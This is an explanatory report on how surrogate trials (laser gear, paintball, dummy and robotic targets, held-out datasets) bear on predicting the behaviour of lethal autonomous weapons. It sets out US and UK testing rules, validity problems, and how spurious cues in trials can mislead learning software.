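# How well surrogate trials predict the behaviour of lethal autonomous weapons

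## What is a surrogate trial, and why are autonomous weapons tested with substitutes?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Armies test such weapons before they use them, but a fully realistic test would mean using the weapon against real enemies among real civilians, so they run surrogate trials instead. A surrogate trial replaces the ammunition, target, enemy, bystanders or surroundings with a safer or cheaper stand-in, such as a laser pulse for a missile or an inflatable tank for a real one. The trial's validity is the degree to which its result supports a conclusion about use in war. Validity depends on the conclusion as much as on the trial, so the same trial can be good evidence for one claim about a weapon and nearly worthless for another.

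### Autonomous and remotely operated weapons

The definition above follows, almost word for word, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. In June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, whereas a person selects them for a remotely operated weapon. The pilot of a remotely operated drone, even one on another continent, watches the video, chooses the vehicle to strike and gives the order. Human Rights Watch (2023) gives such armed drones as an example of semi-autonomous weapons, the US term for weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as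 long as a person chooses the target. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, likens it to today's precision-guided weapons.

The distinction between autonomous weapons and others is narrow when an operator chooses a group of targets. Under the US definitions, an operator who sends a missile against one particular formation of enemy tanks has selected the target. An operator who sends it against any tank of a certain model has not, because the missile then picks which tank. A United Nations group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons made much the same distinction in September 2026. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, as its chair, Robert in den Bosch, later told delegates preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries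 backed the text. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, in den Bosch also said that the group's characterization depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. By the same reasoning, if a drone has an autonomous mode, someone ought to test that mode, even if the maker meant it only as a backup for a lost radio link.

Weapons that could acquire and engage targets by themselves already existed in 2017. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, found that most were defensive systems, used under human supervision against attacks too fast for a person to respond to. The only offensive type they knew of was the loitering weapon, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack.

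### The steps of an engagement

An engagement has six steps: search, detect, classify, decide, fire and assess. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering weapon that attacks radars, can serve as an example. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, describes how it works in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026).

1. **Search.** The crew launches the weapon towards an area without knowing where any radar is, and it orbits there, listening.
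2. **Detect.** Its sensor picks up a radar emission.
3. **Classify.** Its software compares the signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars.
4. **Decide.** If the match is good enough, the weapon commits to the attack. If the radar stops emitting, it breaks off.
5. **Fire.** It dives on the radar. The weapon is its own ammunition.
6. **Assess.** Someone, or some other sensor, has to find out what it hit, since the Harpy no longer exists.

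A person operating a drone remotely may do all six steps, or may leave the searching and detecting to software and do the rest. In an autonomous weapon, the machine does everything from search to fire. The fourth step, choosing the target, determines whether a weapon is autonomous. If the machine does that step, the weapon is autonomous even if a human does the searching and the damage assessment.

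People still have a part in step four, because they decided beforehand that hostile radars were lawful targets, built the signal library and set how close a match had to be. Sari argues that target selection is a long process divided between people and machine, and that the machine takes over the judgement that this particular object, here and now, belongs to the category. In his example, a sensor has to tell a mobile rocket launcher from an ice-cream van. A person can decide in advance that rocket launchers are fair targets, but that doesn't establish which of the two the sensor has found. A trial of an autonomous weapon most needs to examine this judgement about the individual object, which is harder to test than whether a missile flies straight.

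### Why nobody can test the real thing

The most obvious reason for using substitutes is that no army may shoot at people to test a weapon. This also limits tests of weapons aimed at crewed vehicles. In battle, a tank's crew may reverse it into a tree line, or run the engine for ten minutes and then let it sit cold for three hours. The tank on a test range is empty, so it stands still or moves along a track by remote control.

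Bystanders pose a worse problem. Attacking them is the error that matters most, but it is also the one testers are least free to provoke, because directly observing how often a weapon attacks civilians would mean putting civilians where it could attack them. Removing the warhead only partly helps, since a drone diving at speed can kill by impact alone.

Testers also need substitutes because an enemy will not supply its newest vehicles or reveal how it plans to hide them. The US Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and decoys among the causes of weapon failure. A friendly unit can imitate the tricks its intelligence officers already know about, but not those an enemy is keeping secret until war.

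Combat produces some evidence that no test range could. But the US Department of Defense defines fielding as operational use, as distinct from tests, exercises and experiments, so the first combat reports arrive after the decision to trust the weapon has been made. Combat records are also poor. Often nobody can establish who was in a burnt-out vehicle, and no log records a tank that the weapon flew past without detecting.

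### What a trial can replace

Testers can put a stand-in for six different things.

| Replaced | Plain example | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ammunition | A laser pulse instead of a missile | Flight time, fragments, duds |
| Target | An inflatable tank instead of a real one | Weight, engine heat, a crew |
| Enemy | Soldiers of the same army playing the other side | Secrets, hatred, fear of death |
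| Bystanders | Mannequins in civilian clothes | People who run, hide or gather to look |
| Surroundings | A desert range instead of a town | Traffic, smoke, walls |
| Consequences | A referee who declares a vehicle destroyed | Wrecks, casualties, and what survivors do next |

The last row is easy to overlook. People on both sides probably behave differently in an exercise because those counted as dead are unharmed and nobody has to live with a mistake.

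Trials differ in which of these they keep real. A team that fires a live warhead into a retired tank uses real ammunition but no real crew, enemy or bystanders. An exercise with hundreds of soldiers has real, thinking opponents, but laser transmitters replace the ammunition. A computer simulation replaces all six, though testers can run it a million times. No trial keeps all six real, so the sensible choice depends on what the testers want to know.

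The type of trial also depends on the stage the weapon has reached. Engineers run developmental tests while they are still building a system, to find faults and check specifications. For example, they might fly a drone's camera past the same tank hull at twenty different heights and note where recognition fails. In an operational test, typical users work the system under conditions meant to resemble combat, to determine whether it is fit for use. The US Department of Defense requires both kinds for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Both are surrogate trials, because even in an operational test the testers' colleagues play the enemy.

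### What the law asks of an attack

Which abilities a trial should measure is both a military and a legal question. Three rules of the law of war come up repeatedly. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Attackers also may not target people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause incidental civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and to choose means and methods that spare civilians as far as feasible. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these rules more fully than any other treaty, and its Article 36 obliges parties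 to check the legality of new weapons.

All of these duties fall on people. Lawyers disagree about what that means once a machine picks the target. According to Sari's Lieber Institute post, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that humans must make every legal judgement before they activate the weapon, and must satisfy themselves then that every strike it might carry out, over the whole area and period of its use, will be lawful. Sari replies that nobody can verify a particular target before the weapon has found one, so the machine has to do part of the verifying. He would allow this only where the operator can anticipate how the machine will perform the task.

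The two positions have similar implications for testing. Under both, a commander needs to forecast what the weapon will do when nobody is there to correct it, and before the weapon is first used in war, that forecast has to rest largely on surrogate trials. The ICRC's position arguably requires more of the trials, since it covers every possible strike. Governments have moved in the same direction. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft of the expert group's report, delegates provisionally agreed to prohibit the use of these weapons where users cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires.

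### Three questions about validity

Suppose a company builds a drone to hunt armoured vehicles and tests it on a desert range. The drone circles over an assigned area for up to an hour, looks down through an ordinary camera and a heat-sensing one, and dives on whatever it classifies as armour. For the trial, the company sets out ten retired tanks, with heaters in their engine bays to imitate running engines, and ten army trucks. The test drones carry no warheads and break off each dive at the last moment. They dive on nine of the tanks and none of the trucks, and the company reports that its drone finds 90 percent of enemy armour and makes no mistakes.

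A trial has what social scientists call construct validity if it measures the ability that matters. The army wants a drone that attacks enemy armour and leaves everything else alone, but the trial barely tests the second part. It included trucks, which are easy to tell from tanks, but no armoured ambulance, no tank belonging to the army's own side, and no crew climbing out to surrender. Tanks are also a favourable case. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) puts them among the objects that are military by nature, for which the risk of striking a protected civilian object is significantly lower than for, say, a bus that soldiers are using temporarily. But that lower risk assumes that the object really is a tank, which is what the drone has to determine. A better trial would include the hard cases and count both the targets that the drone found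 and the non-targets that it left alone. It needs both counts because a drone that never attacked anything would have a perfect record on the second. The US definition of failure allows for this, since the aim is to reduce unintended engagements (force used against people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to attack) to acceptable levels while the weapon still does its job.

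A trial has internal validity if the system, rather than the set-up, caused the result. Every tank on the range had a heater and no truck did, so a much cruder drone that dived on anything hot could have earned the same score. The staff may also have parked the tanks on concrete pads and the trucks on sand, or the crew who drew the search area may have known where the tanks stood. Such flaws can arise without bad faith, and ordinary experimental practice can remove them. Testers can heat half of the trucks, leave half of the tanks cold, shuffle the parking places and keep the layout from the crew. If the drones still find nine tanks in ten and spare the trucks, heat and concrete are no longer plausible explanations. These controls would not solve the first problem, because the trial would still include no ambulances.

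Even a well-run trial may not show how a weapon will behave in other conditions. This is the problem of external validity, and it accounts for most of the difficulty in testing autonomous weapons. A weapon tested in a desert in clear weather, for example, may be used in a wet country with villages. Engineers call such a difference between test conditions and conditions of use a distribution shift. Boulanin and Verbruggen reported in 2017 that the performance of automatic target recognition, a technology that dates from the 1970s, fell rapidly as surroundings became more cluttered and the weather worsened. Machine vision has improved enormously since then, so the size of the drop today is an open question for each system.

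Even if the drone recognised targets equally well in both places, its score on the range might not hold elsewhere. Suppose it recognises 90 percent of tanks and mistakes 2 percent of other vehicles for tanks, wherever it flies. On the range, with ten tanks and ten trucks, it would attack on average nine tanks and 0.2 trucks, so about 98 percent of its attacks would be correct. If the same ten tanks were in a district with 990 civilian cars, lorries and tractors, and drones of this type inspected each vehicle once, they would attack on average nine tanks and about twenty civilian vehicles, so fewer than a third of their attacks would be correct. The desert trial would probably not have revealed this problem, since a drone with a 2 percent error rate has about a four in five chance of inspecting ten trucks without mistaking any for a tank.

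## What do military rules require a test to show?

The desert trial would fall short of US rules, because nobody in it tried to fool the drone. In Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense calls for testing, training and tactics that together give "sufficient confidence" of three things. The weapon must function as anticipated in realistic operational environments, against adversaries who observe its behaviour and change tactics to defeat it. It must complete engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, and break off or ask an operator if it can't. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

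In the 2012 version, the US Department of Defense wrote that these measures would "ensure" such performance. The newer wording is more accurate, since no finite set of trials can ensure how a weapon behaves in a future war. It is also easier to meet, because the department doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient. The required standard depends on the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a drone hunting tanks near villages presumably needs stronger evidence than a gun shooting down missiles at sea. But the directive specifies no error rate, sample size or confidence level, and leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The department kept "to ensure" in the directive's section on testing, so the change of verb may matter less than it seems. Human Rights Watch concluded that the 2023 text revised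 the earlier policy without radically changing it.

The rules are less explicit about civilians than about enemies. Before a weapon enters formal development, officials must verify that its design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. Before fielding, they must verify that tests assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. No item on either list requires anyone to measure how often the weapon attacks something it shouldn't. The language about unintended engagements arguably implies such a measurement, but a programme office could read it otherwise.

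### Which weapons need senior approval

Under US Department of Defense rules, three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that plans for adequate tests exist. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three consider the test results and a completed legal review. They must also confirm that testers have shown how quickly engineers can reprogram the weapon to correct unintended behaviour discovered later. This requirement is sensible, and it implies that the tests will miss some unintended behaviour.

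Four kinds of weapon skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- defensive weapons that engage objects under an operator's supervision, to protect bases or crewed vehicles and ships from very fast or massed attacks;
- supervised weapons that engage objects to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

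A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision would therefore be exempt from the review, but an American copy of the Harpy would need it. Exempt weapons still need testing, however the military buys them. The directive does not cover mines.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use them, whereas the United Nations expert group looked at what a system can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that some weapons capable of full autonomy count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Its example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Commanders are not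 allowed to switch an exempt weapon to unapproved autonomous use, but senior officials don't have to review tests of an ability that the military doesn't plan to use.

Even a planned use can become hard to classify during an attack. In a scenario from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation, which counts as a target group selected by a person. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether a person still selected the targets. A trial in which the tanks stay in formation would not cover this case.

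A modified weapon must go through both rounds of approval again if it falls outside what the officials approved before. The US Department of Defense lists substantial differences in algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures as reasons for new approval. The desert drone would probably need it if engineers retrained the drone for a wet country with villages, though the department gives no measure of "substantial". The rule is less clear about a weapon that stays the same while the enemy changes. The department then relies mostly on the service that owns the weapon, which has to monitor the weapon's surroundings and order more tests if changes there threaten confidence in it.

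Outsiders can't see how strictly officials apply these rules. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons after the 2023 revision. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent.

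### The 2026 revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but as of early December no new text seems to have been published, and no waiver has come to light. Because the Pentagon discloses so little about its reviews, this is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

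In his memorandum, Trump told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test AI systems rigorously. The White House defined robustness as the ability to keep performing under varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions. Taken literally, this definition would require testing beyond the environment where a commander expects to fight. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks, and asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops.

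In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law. Arms Control Today reported that the bill would require weapons to record the data and logic behind each target selection, and the military to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records would let analysts compare a weapon's behaviour in trials with its later behaviour, which is very hard for outsiders to do today. The Pentagon is meanwhile building an Autonomous Warfare Command around these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described guidance that came two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command.

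### Four datasets and a hidden exam

Directive 3000.09 gives little guidance on how testers should gather their evidence. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), or Manual 5000.101, is much more detailed. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and divides the data for a machine-learning model into four sets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Do developers see it? |
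|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Yes |
| Validation | Check its learning and adjust its settings | Yes |
| Test | Measure the trained model's abilities and limits | Yes, they share it with testers |
| Independent test | Judge its performance in operation | No |

The independent test set matters most. Developers who can see a test set tend to tune their model to it, often without meaning to, and the score then overstates what the model can do elsewhere. The Department of Defense therefore requires testers to withhold the independent set and exclude anything that appears in the other three sets. But this exclusion still allows near-copies. Two frames taken a second apart in one video count as different items, even though they show the same tank in the same light. Testers could fill the set with such frames and still comply with the rule, but they would learn almost nothing new.

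The manual partly addresses this by requiring test samples from both inside and outside the training conditions. For a drone trained on desert footage, the unfamiliar samples might show tanks in snow or under camouflage nets. The test set should also represent real operations and allow for erroneous inputs. But the Department of Defense does not specify what proportion of samples must be unfamiliar. It also allows the whole set to be synthetic, in which case the result depends on how well someone has checked the simulation. Testers can also include only conditions they have thought of.

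The manual calls for measures such as accuracy (the share of all classifications that are correct), precision (here, the share of attacks that hit real targets) and recall (the share of real targets found). In the district with ten tanks and 990 civilian vehicles, the drone from the desert trial would have 90 percent recall and about 98 percent accuracy but only 31 percent precision, so a company that reported accuracy alone could make a dangerous weapon look excellent. A drone that never attacked anything would have even higher accuracy, at 99 percent.

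Testers must also define what makes a test adequate. The Department of Defense suggests, for example, measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and checking whether the test data contain the combinations of features found in the operational environment. These measurements require access to the developer's training data, which the department tells programme managers to secure through contracts.

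A scene can be described by four features: weather (dry or wet), cover (open or wooded), engine (hot or cold) and vehicle (tank or truck). These combine in 16 ways and contain 24 possible pairs, such as "wet and wooded" or "cold and tank". The desert trial used only two of the 16 combinations, since every tank had a heater and no truck did, and covered 11 of the 24 pairs. The missing pairs include hot trucks and cold tanks. Five well-chosen combinations would cover all 24 pairs. Checking which pairs a trial covers takes little effort and catches a common design flaw, but it can't catch a problem that involves three features at once or a feature nobody listed.

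### What the manual leaves out

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled, such as pictures marked "tank" or "truck". The Department of Defense excluded reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. It also excluded generative AI, which includes the large language models behind chatbots. The department promised to update the manual when test procedures for these methods mature, but it set no date, and no update seems to be public.

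The exclusion leaves testers without an agreed procedure for some of the software a weapon may use during an engagement. A drone's image classifier may come from supervised learning, while reinforcement learning has shaped how the drone manoeuvres or how a swarm divides up its targets. A language model might turn a commander's order into a search plan. Testers can check the classifier against labelled pictures, but a manoeuvre has no single correct label, and each action changes what the drone sees next. Directive 3000.09 still requires tests of such weapons. The lack of a procedure matters more than it did in 2024, because the White House now wants the most advanced AI models broadly available across the national security agencies.

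The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) gives non-binding advice, mainly to government teams that test weapons during development. It covers systems that act physically and use machine learning or complex programmed rules, but not software that only advises a person.

Its authors describe requirements for autonomous behaviour as often too broad, inconsistent or impossible to test, and warn that opaque AI components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. They also say that autonomy shifts responsibility for safety from the user towards the designer, developer and tester. A soldier can stop firing a faulty rifle, but may be unable to stop a faulty drone after launch.

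The Department of Defense recommends repeated testing throughout development, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and assurance cases, which are structured arguments that tie each claim about a system to evidence. It also recommends runtime assurance, in which a separate safeguard monitors the system as it operates and intervenes when it leaves safe limits. When nobody can fully test a model's behaviour in advance, testing the safeguard may be more realistic. This approach works well for keeping a weapon inside a boundary on a map, but less well for telling an ambulance from a troop carrier, because the safeguard would have to solve the same recognition problem as the weapon.

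### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's Ministry of Defence focuses more on who is responsible for a system. Its *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is an internal directive on military AI, including weapons. It applies five ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022. Defence organisations appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and project teams assess the ethical risks of what they build. The riskiest projects need more senior approval.

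The reliability principle bears most directly on trials. The 2022 policy requires systems to perform as expected within acceptable limits, and the ministry has to keep reviewing and testing those limits, particularly when a system learns or moves to a new context. This resembles the American rule on modified weapons, but it more clearly covers an unaltered weapon used in a new place. Neither government sets a general numerical pass mark, so somebody has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and it matters a great deal who that is and how much time they have.

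### Who checks the tests

In the United States, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued Manual 5000.101, does much of that work. The armed services mostly run their own operational tests. The director sets standards for those tests, approves the test plans of major programmes and evaluates whether weapons under the office's oversight have met the Department of Defense's standard. A service that has spent ten years on a weapon usually wants to buy it, so Congress created the post in 1983 to have someone independent of the services report on the results.

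In May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46, leaving 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. His memo cited an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes properly.

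The Pentagon's side has some support, since the services kept their own test agencies and the legal duty to test didn't change. But testing learned behaviour takes more specialist work than testing a shell. Someone has to compare datasets, question the choice of scenarios and notice flaws such as all the tanks being warm. With half the staff, the office can presumably do this work for fewer weapons, or less thoroughly.

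In 2026, the Pentagon requested a budget that would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today. The Senate committee's draft, which largely follows a bill by Reed and Senator Chris Coons, would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as anticipated against adversaries that adapt.

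## What can be learned from paintball, laser rounds and dummy targets?

A hidden set of pictures can measure how well a weapon's software tells people and objects apart, but not whether the whole machine, with its motors and gun, hits what the software chose. To find that out, testers have to let the machine shoot. If the intended target is a person, they can fire paint, foam or a laser at a real person, or bullets at a mannequin.

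| Stand-in | How a hit registers | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Paintball | A capsule bursts and leaves dye | Long range, speed, penetration |
| Marking round | A cartridge from an adapted gun leaves coloured soap | Long range, penetration |
| Foam ball or dart | An observer sees it strike | Almost everything except the need to aim |
| Laser gear | Detectors on a person or vehicle sense a pulse | Flight time, drop, penetration |
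| Mannequin | Bullets leave holes or trip a sensor | Movement, body heat, choices |
| Robotic target | A computer logs the hit and the figure drops | Legs, faces, fear |

### Aiming and recognition at paintball range

Paint and soap mark where a shot landed, so there is no need to argue about it afterwards. Marking rounds also keep the feel of a real gun. *Effects of Coping-Related Traits and Psychophysiological Stress Responses*, a study of police recruits, used pistols of the recruits' own duty model, adapted to fire coloured soap. But the recruits shot from about 5 metres, and paintball guns also have a short range.

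Suppose a robot fires at a person 50 metres away who jogs across its line of fire at 3 metres a second. Ignoring drag, a paintball travelling at 90 metres a second takes 0.56 seconds to arrive, so the robot has to aim about 1.7 metres ahead of the person. A bullet at 900 metres a second needs a lead of only 0.17 metres. If the robot fires level, the paintball also drops about 1.5 metres on the way, while the bullet drops about 1.5 centimetres. Drag increases the paintball's flight time, lead and drop, and the person has more than half a second to stop or turn.

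The short range, by contrast, makes recognition easier. In a 4K camera with a 60-degree field of view, someone 1.8 metres tall is about 200 pixels high at 30 metres, but at 300 metres they are only 20 pixels high and fill a hundredth of the image area. A rifle 5 centimetres thick is about half a pixel wide at 300 metres, so the robot could hardly tell it from a spade. A tenfold zoom would restore the detail, but the camera would then cover only a hundredth of the scene at a time.

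A paintball trial makes aiming harder than in combat and recognition easier, and these errors can offset each other in the overall score. A robot might recognise 95 percent of the enemy soldiers on a paintball range and hit 40 percent of those it recognises, which gives 38 percent overall. In combat, it might recognise 45 percent and hit 85 percent of those, which also gives 38 percent. The overall score would be the same even though the robot was much worse at telling who is who. Testers therefore need to log recognition and shooting separately. A missed paintball is weak evidence, but a recognition failure is strong evidence against the robot, because a robot that confuses people with clutter at 30 metres will probably do no better at 300.

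### The Navy's foam-ball contest

On 22 May 2019 a US Navy engineering centre in Panama City, Florida, held a contest for robots that selected and shot their own targets. Conner (2019) reports in *X-Department dominates competition, wins 2019 Director’s Cup* that the robots had to explore a cluttered scene, tell enemy snipers from various non-targets and "neutralize" the snipers, all without human intervention. The defence technology outlet C4ISRNET reported that the contest took place in a hockey rink, that the robots shot foam balls and that the snipers were turrets.

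Three teams from the centre's departments each started with a Jackal, a small wheeled vehicle made by Clearpath Robotics, whose *Eyes on the Prize* describes the set-up. They added laser scanners, motion sensors, a stereo camera for classifying images, an Nvidia computer and a Nerf toy gun. The winners replaced most of the toy gun with their own hopper and motors, which made it more accurate. Besides the sniper hunt, the robots competed in accuracy, classification, navigation and countering other ground robots.

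In the sniper hunt, a robot had to navigate the rink, find the snipers, hit them and return to its starting point. It earned a bonus for speed and lost points for hitting anything other than a target and for each shot beyond ten at the same target. The Science and Technology Department won with a robot called Dingo's Revenge, but the Navy's announcement gave no scores, so outsiders can't tell how often any robot hit something that wasn't a target.

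The penalty for wrong hits was a good idea, but it didn't cover wrong decisions. A robot that fired at a non-target and missed lost no points, and foam balls often miss. A single points total may also let a team make up for a wrong hit by finishing quickly, which the law of war doesn't allow.

The organisers mainly wanted to train new engineers and get departments working together, so it would be unfair to judge the contest as a weapons test. It is better evidence of how easy such machines are to build. In earlier contests, teams built their own vehicles and had to steer them by hand. With a ready-made vehicle, small teams needed little more than a year to build robots that could select and shoot targets.

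No military seems to have published a trial in which an autonomous weapon fired paintballs or marking rounds at people. The few public accounts of related exercises mostly involve live ammunition and human control. In a 2017 exercise in Michigan, a robotic armoured vehicle fired a machine gun to cover American soldiers crossing a simulated minefield. The Daily Beast's *Robotic Gunner Screened Human Soldiers in U.S. Army War Game* reported that operators in a second vehicle controlled both the robot and its gun by radio. An Army official quoted in Defense One's *US Army Now Holding Drills With Ground Robots That Shoot* (2018) said that such a weapon doesn't fire until the person responsible allows it. Another Army vehicle, Wingman, could detect targets automatically but left the selection to its user, according to the U.S. Army's *Wingman program developing armed robotic vehicles to be controlled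 by soldiers*. These events can't show how well a machine chooses targets, though they may show that the guns and radios work.

### Laser gear

Armies have used lasers in mock battles since around 1980. In the American system, MILES (the Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System), a transmitter on the gun sends a laser pulse when the soldier fires. Detectors on the opponent's harness, helmet or vehicle pick up the pulse and signal a kill or a near miss. A robot could carry the same transmitter. Its software would still have to search for targets, classify them and decide whether to fire, so only the shot would be simulated.

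A laser pulse arrives almost instantly and doesn't drop, so the robot needs no lead. A laser trial would therefore make its aim look better than it is, whereas a paintball trial would make it look worse. The beam also stops at things that a bullet would go through. In Magnuson (2023), *Army to Replace ‘Laser Tag’ System for Soldier Training*, Ray Chandler of Lockheed Martin said that a leaf or a raindrop can send the beam astray and that a cardboard box blocks it. Chandler's company was competing to replace the lasers, but Colonel Michael Simmering of the Army's National Training Center, which used them, had made much the same complaint. He said in Cox (2021), *Army Wants to Finally Replace Decades-Old MILES Gear*, that soldiers could hide from machine-gun fire behind a bush, and that the gear couldn't imitate a tank shooting through a building.

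Lasers don't pass through walls as bullets can, so a trial of an autonomous weapon that used them would miss one kind of civilian harm. Suppose the robot correctly identifies a gunman standing in front of a thin wall. A real burst might also kill a family on the other side, but the lasers would record only the hit on the gunman.

Laser gear can't establish how deadly a weapon is, either. In its report for 2018, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, called mock battles between units the best way to create a complex, evolving battlefield for testing. All the equipment that scored casualties in those battles relied on lasers. The outcomes depended on lethality and survivability figures for each system, so technicians had to update the equipment before the operational test of every new weapon. Because testers supply those figures, the exercise can't show whether a hit would kill.

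The replacement could give testers better records. Lockheed Martin's version tracks where each gun points, calculates the shot from the weapon's ballistics, and records when a soldier aims at someone on their own side. In a trial of an autonomous weapon, such a log would show when a robot aimed at the wrong person but didn't fire, which laser detectors would miss.

Progress has been slow. DOT&E's *Synthetic Training Environment Live Training Systems (STE-LTS)* (2024) reviewed the first new devices, which imitate grenades, mines, mortars and anti-aircraft missiles, and found that unreliable devices and poor network connections had made the mock fighting less realistic. The programme's list of 12 kinds of engagement includes "guided and autonomous weapons", but in January 2026 the Army was still comparing three companies' new devices for simulating ordinary gunfire with the old lasers, according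 to the military media service DVIDS (2026).

### Mannequins that move

A mannequin lets testers fire real bullets at something shaped like a person, so the lead, bullet drop and penetration are real. A fixed one is an easy target. Hedelt (2011), in *MCSC demonstrates Robotic Moving Target System*, described a better kind that the US Marine Corps was evaluating, a plastic figure on an armoured, wheeled base. Its computer recorded whether a shot hit, where on the body and from which direction. When hit, the figure dropped, stayed down for three seconds, then reset and went back to cover, while the others could "run away". In one scenario, the Marines had to shoot three hostage-takers without hitting the female hostage they were escorting.

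The Australian company Marathon built these robots to train human shooters, and about 6,000 Marines had practised on them in a year, according to Marine Corps Times' *These moving robotic targets can modernize any range* (2019).

Robot targets would suit tests of autonomous weapons too, since a robot can repeat the same path at the same speed for every version of the weapon's software, which a person can't. They also cost little. Defense News' *Robot targets may be solution to improving Army marksmanship* (2016) gave a rental price of $35 an hour per robot, with about eight robots in a typical session.

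Marathon's North American president claimed in Janes' *IITSEC 22 Marathon's robotic targets provide new training opportunities* that shooters could raise their hit rate on moving targets from 20 to 80 percent in one session. But some of that gain may come from learning how these particular robots move through repeated practice, and software trained against them could learn the same thing.

The hostage scenario comes closest to testing the choice of target, but it needs some changes. If the only female figure is always the hostage, a weapon can pass the test by sparing female figures, and it would then fail against a male hostage or a female gunman. Testers could also check whether the weapon stops firing once a figure drops. For this purpose the figure should stay down, because one that gets up after three seconds is a poor stand-in for a wounded person.

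### Cues that exist only in the trial

Stand-ins add things to a scene as well as removing them. Paintball players wear goggles, and soldiers in laser exercises wear harnesses studded with detectors. Actkinson studied an early version of the American laser gear at Fort Carson, Colorado, and reported in *Human Factors Evaluation of the Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System* (1980) that reflections from the detectors gave away soldiers' positions at 1,500 metres and more. A camera could also use these reflections to locate soldiers.

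This matters most when developers train or adjust a weapon's software with recordings from trials. Learning software uses whatever separates the examples, even if it has nothing to do with being a combatant. If the enemy soldiers in a trial wear goggles and the civilians are bare-faced mannequins, targeting anyone in goggles works perfectly. If the soldiers run and the civilians stand still, targeting anyone who moves works too. In a war, the goggles rule would miss almost every enemy and might pick out a welder, while the movement rule would miss a sniper lying in wait and attack a child running for shelter.

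The remedy is the same as for the heated tanks in the desert trial. Testers can put goggles and harnesses on some non-targets, take them off some soldiers, and have both kinds of figure move at some times and stand still at others. Some cues are harder to remove. For example, every wheeled mannequin glides, and none has a walking person's legs.

### When being hit doesn't kill

People in mock battles take risks that they might not take under real fire. Actkinson recorded infantry pressing home attacks with enthusiasm after advancing 4 to 6 kilometres on foot, which observers thought highly unusual. The last soldier left in one squad picked up the anti-tank missile, crept into position and "killed" a tank. One unit complained about having to return to barracks. Most of the soldiers found the gear realistic, and 72 percent said it made their vulnerability to direct fire realistic. But 45 percent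 said that it taught them improper use of terrain to a great or very great extent.

Marking rounds restore some of the pressure of a real gunfight. *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* describes a study in which police officers faced armed opponents who fired soap cartridges. The officers felt more stress and shot less accurately, though earlier practice of this kind reduced the effect. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which perceived pressure lowered shooting accuracy by 14.8 percent.

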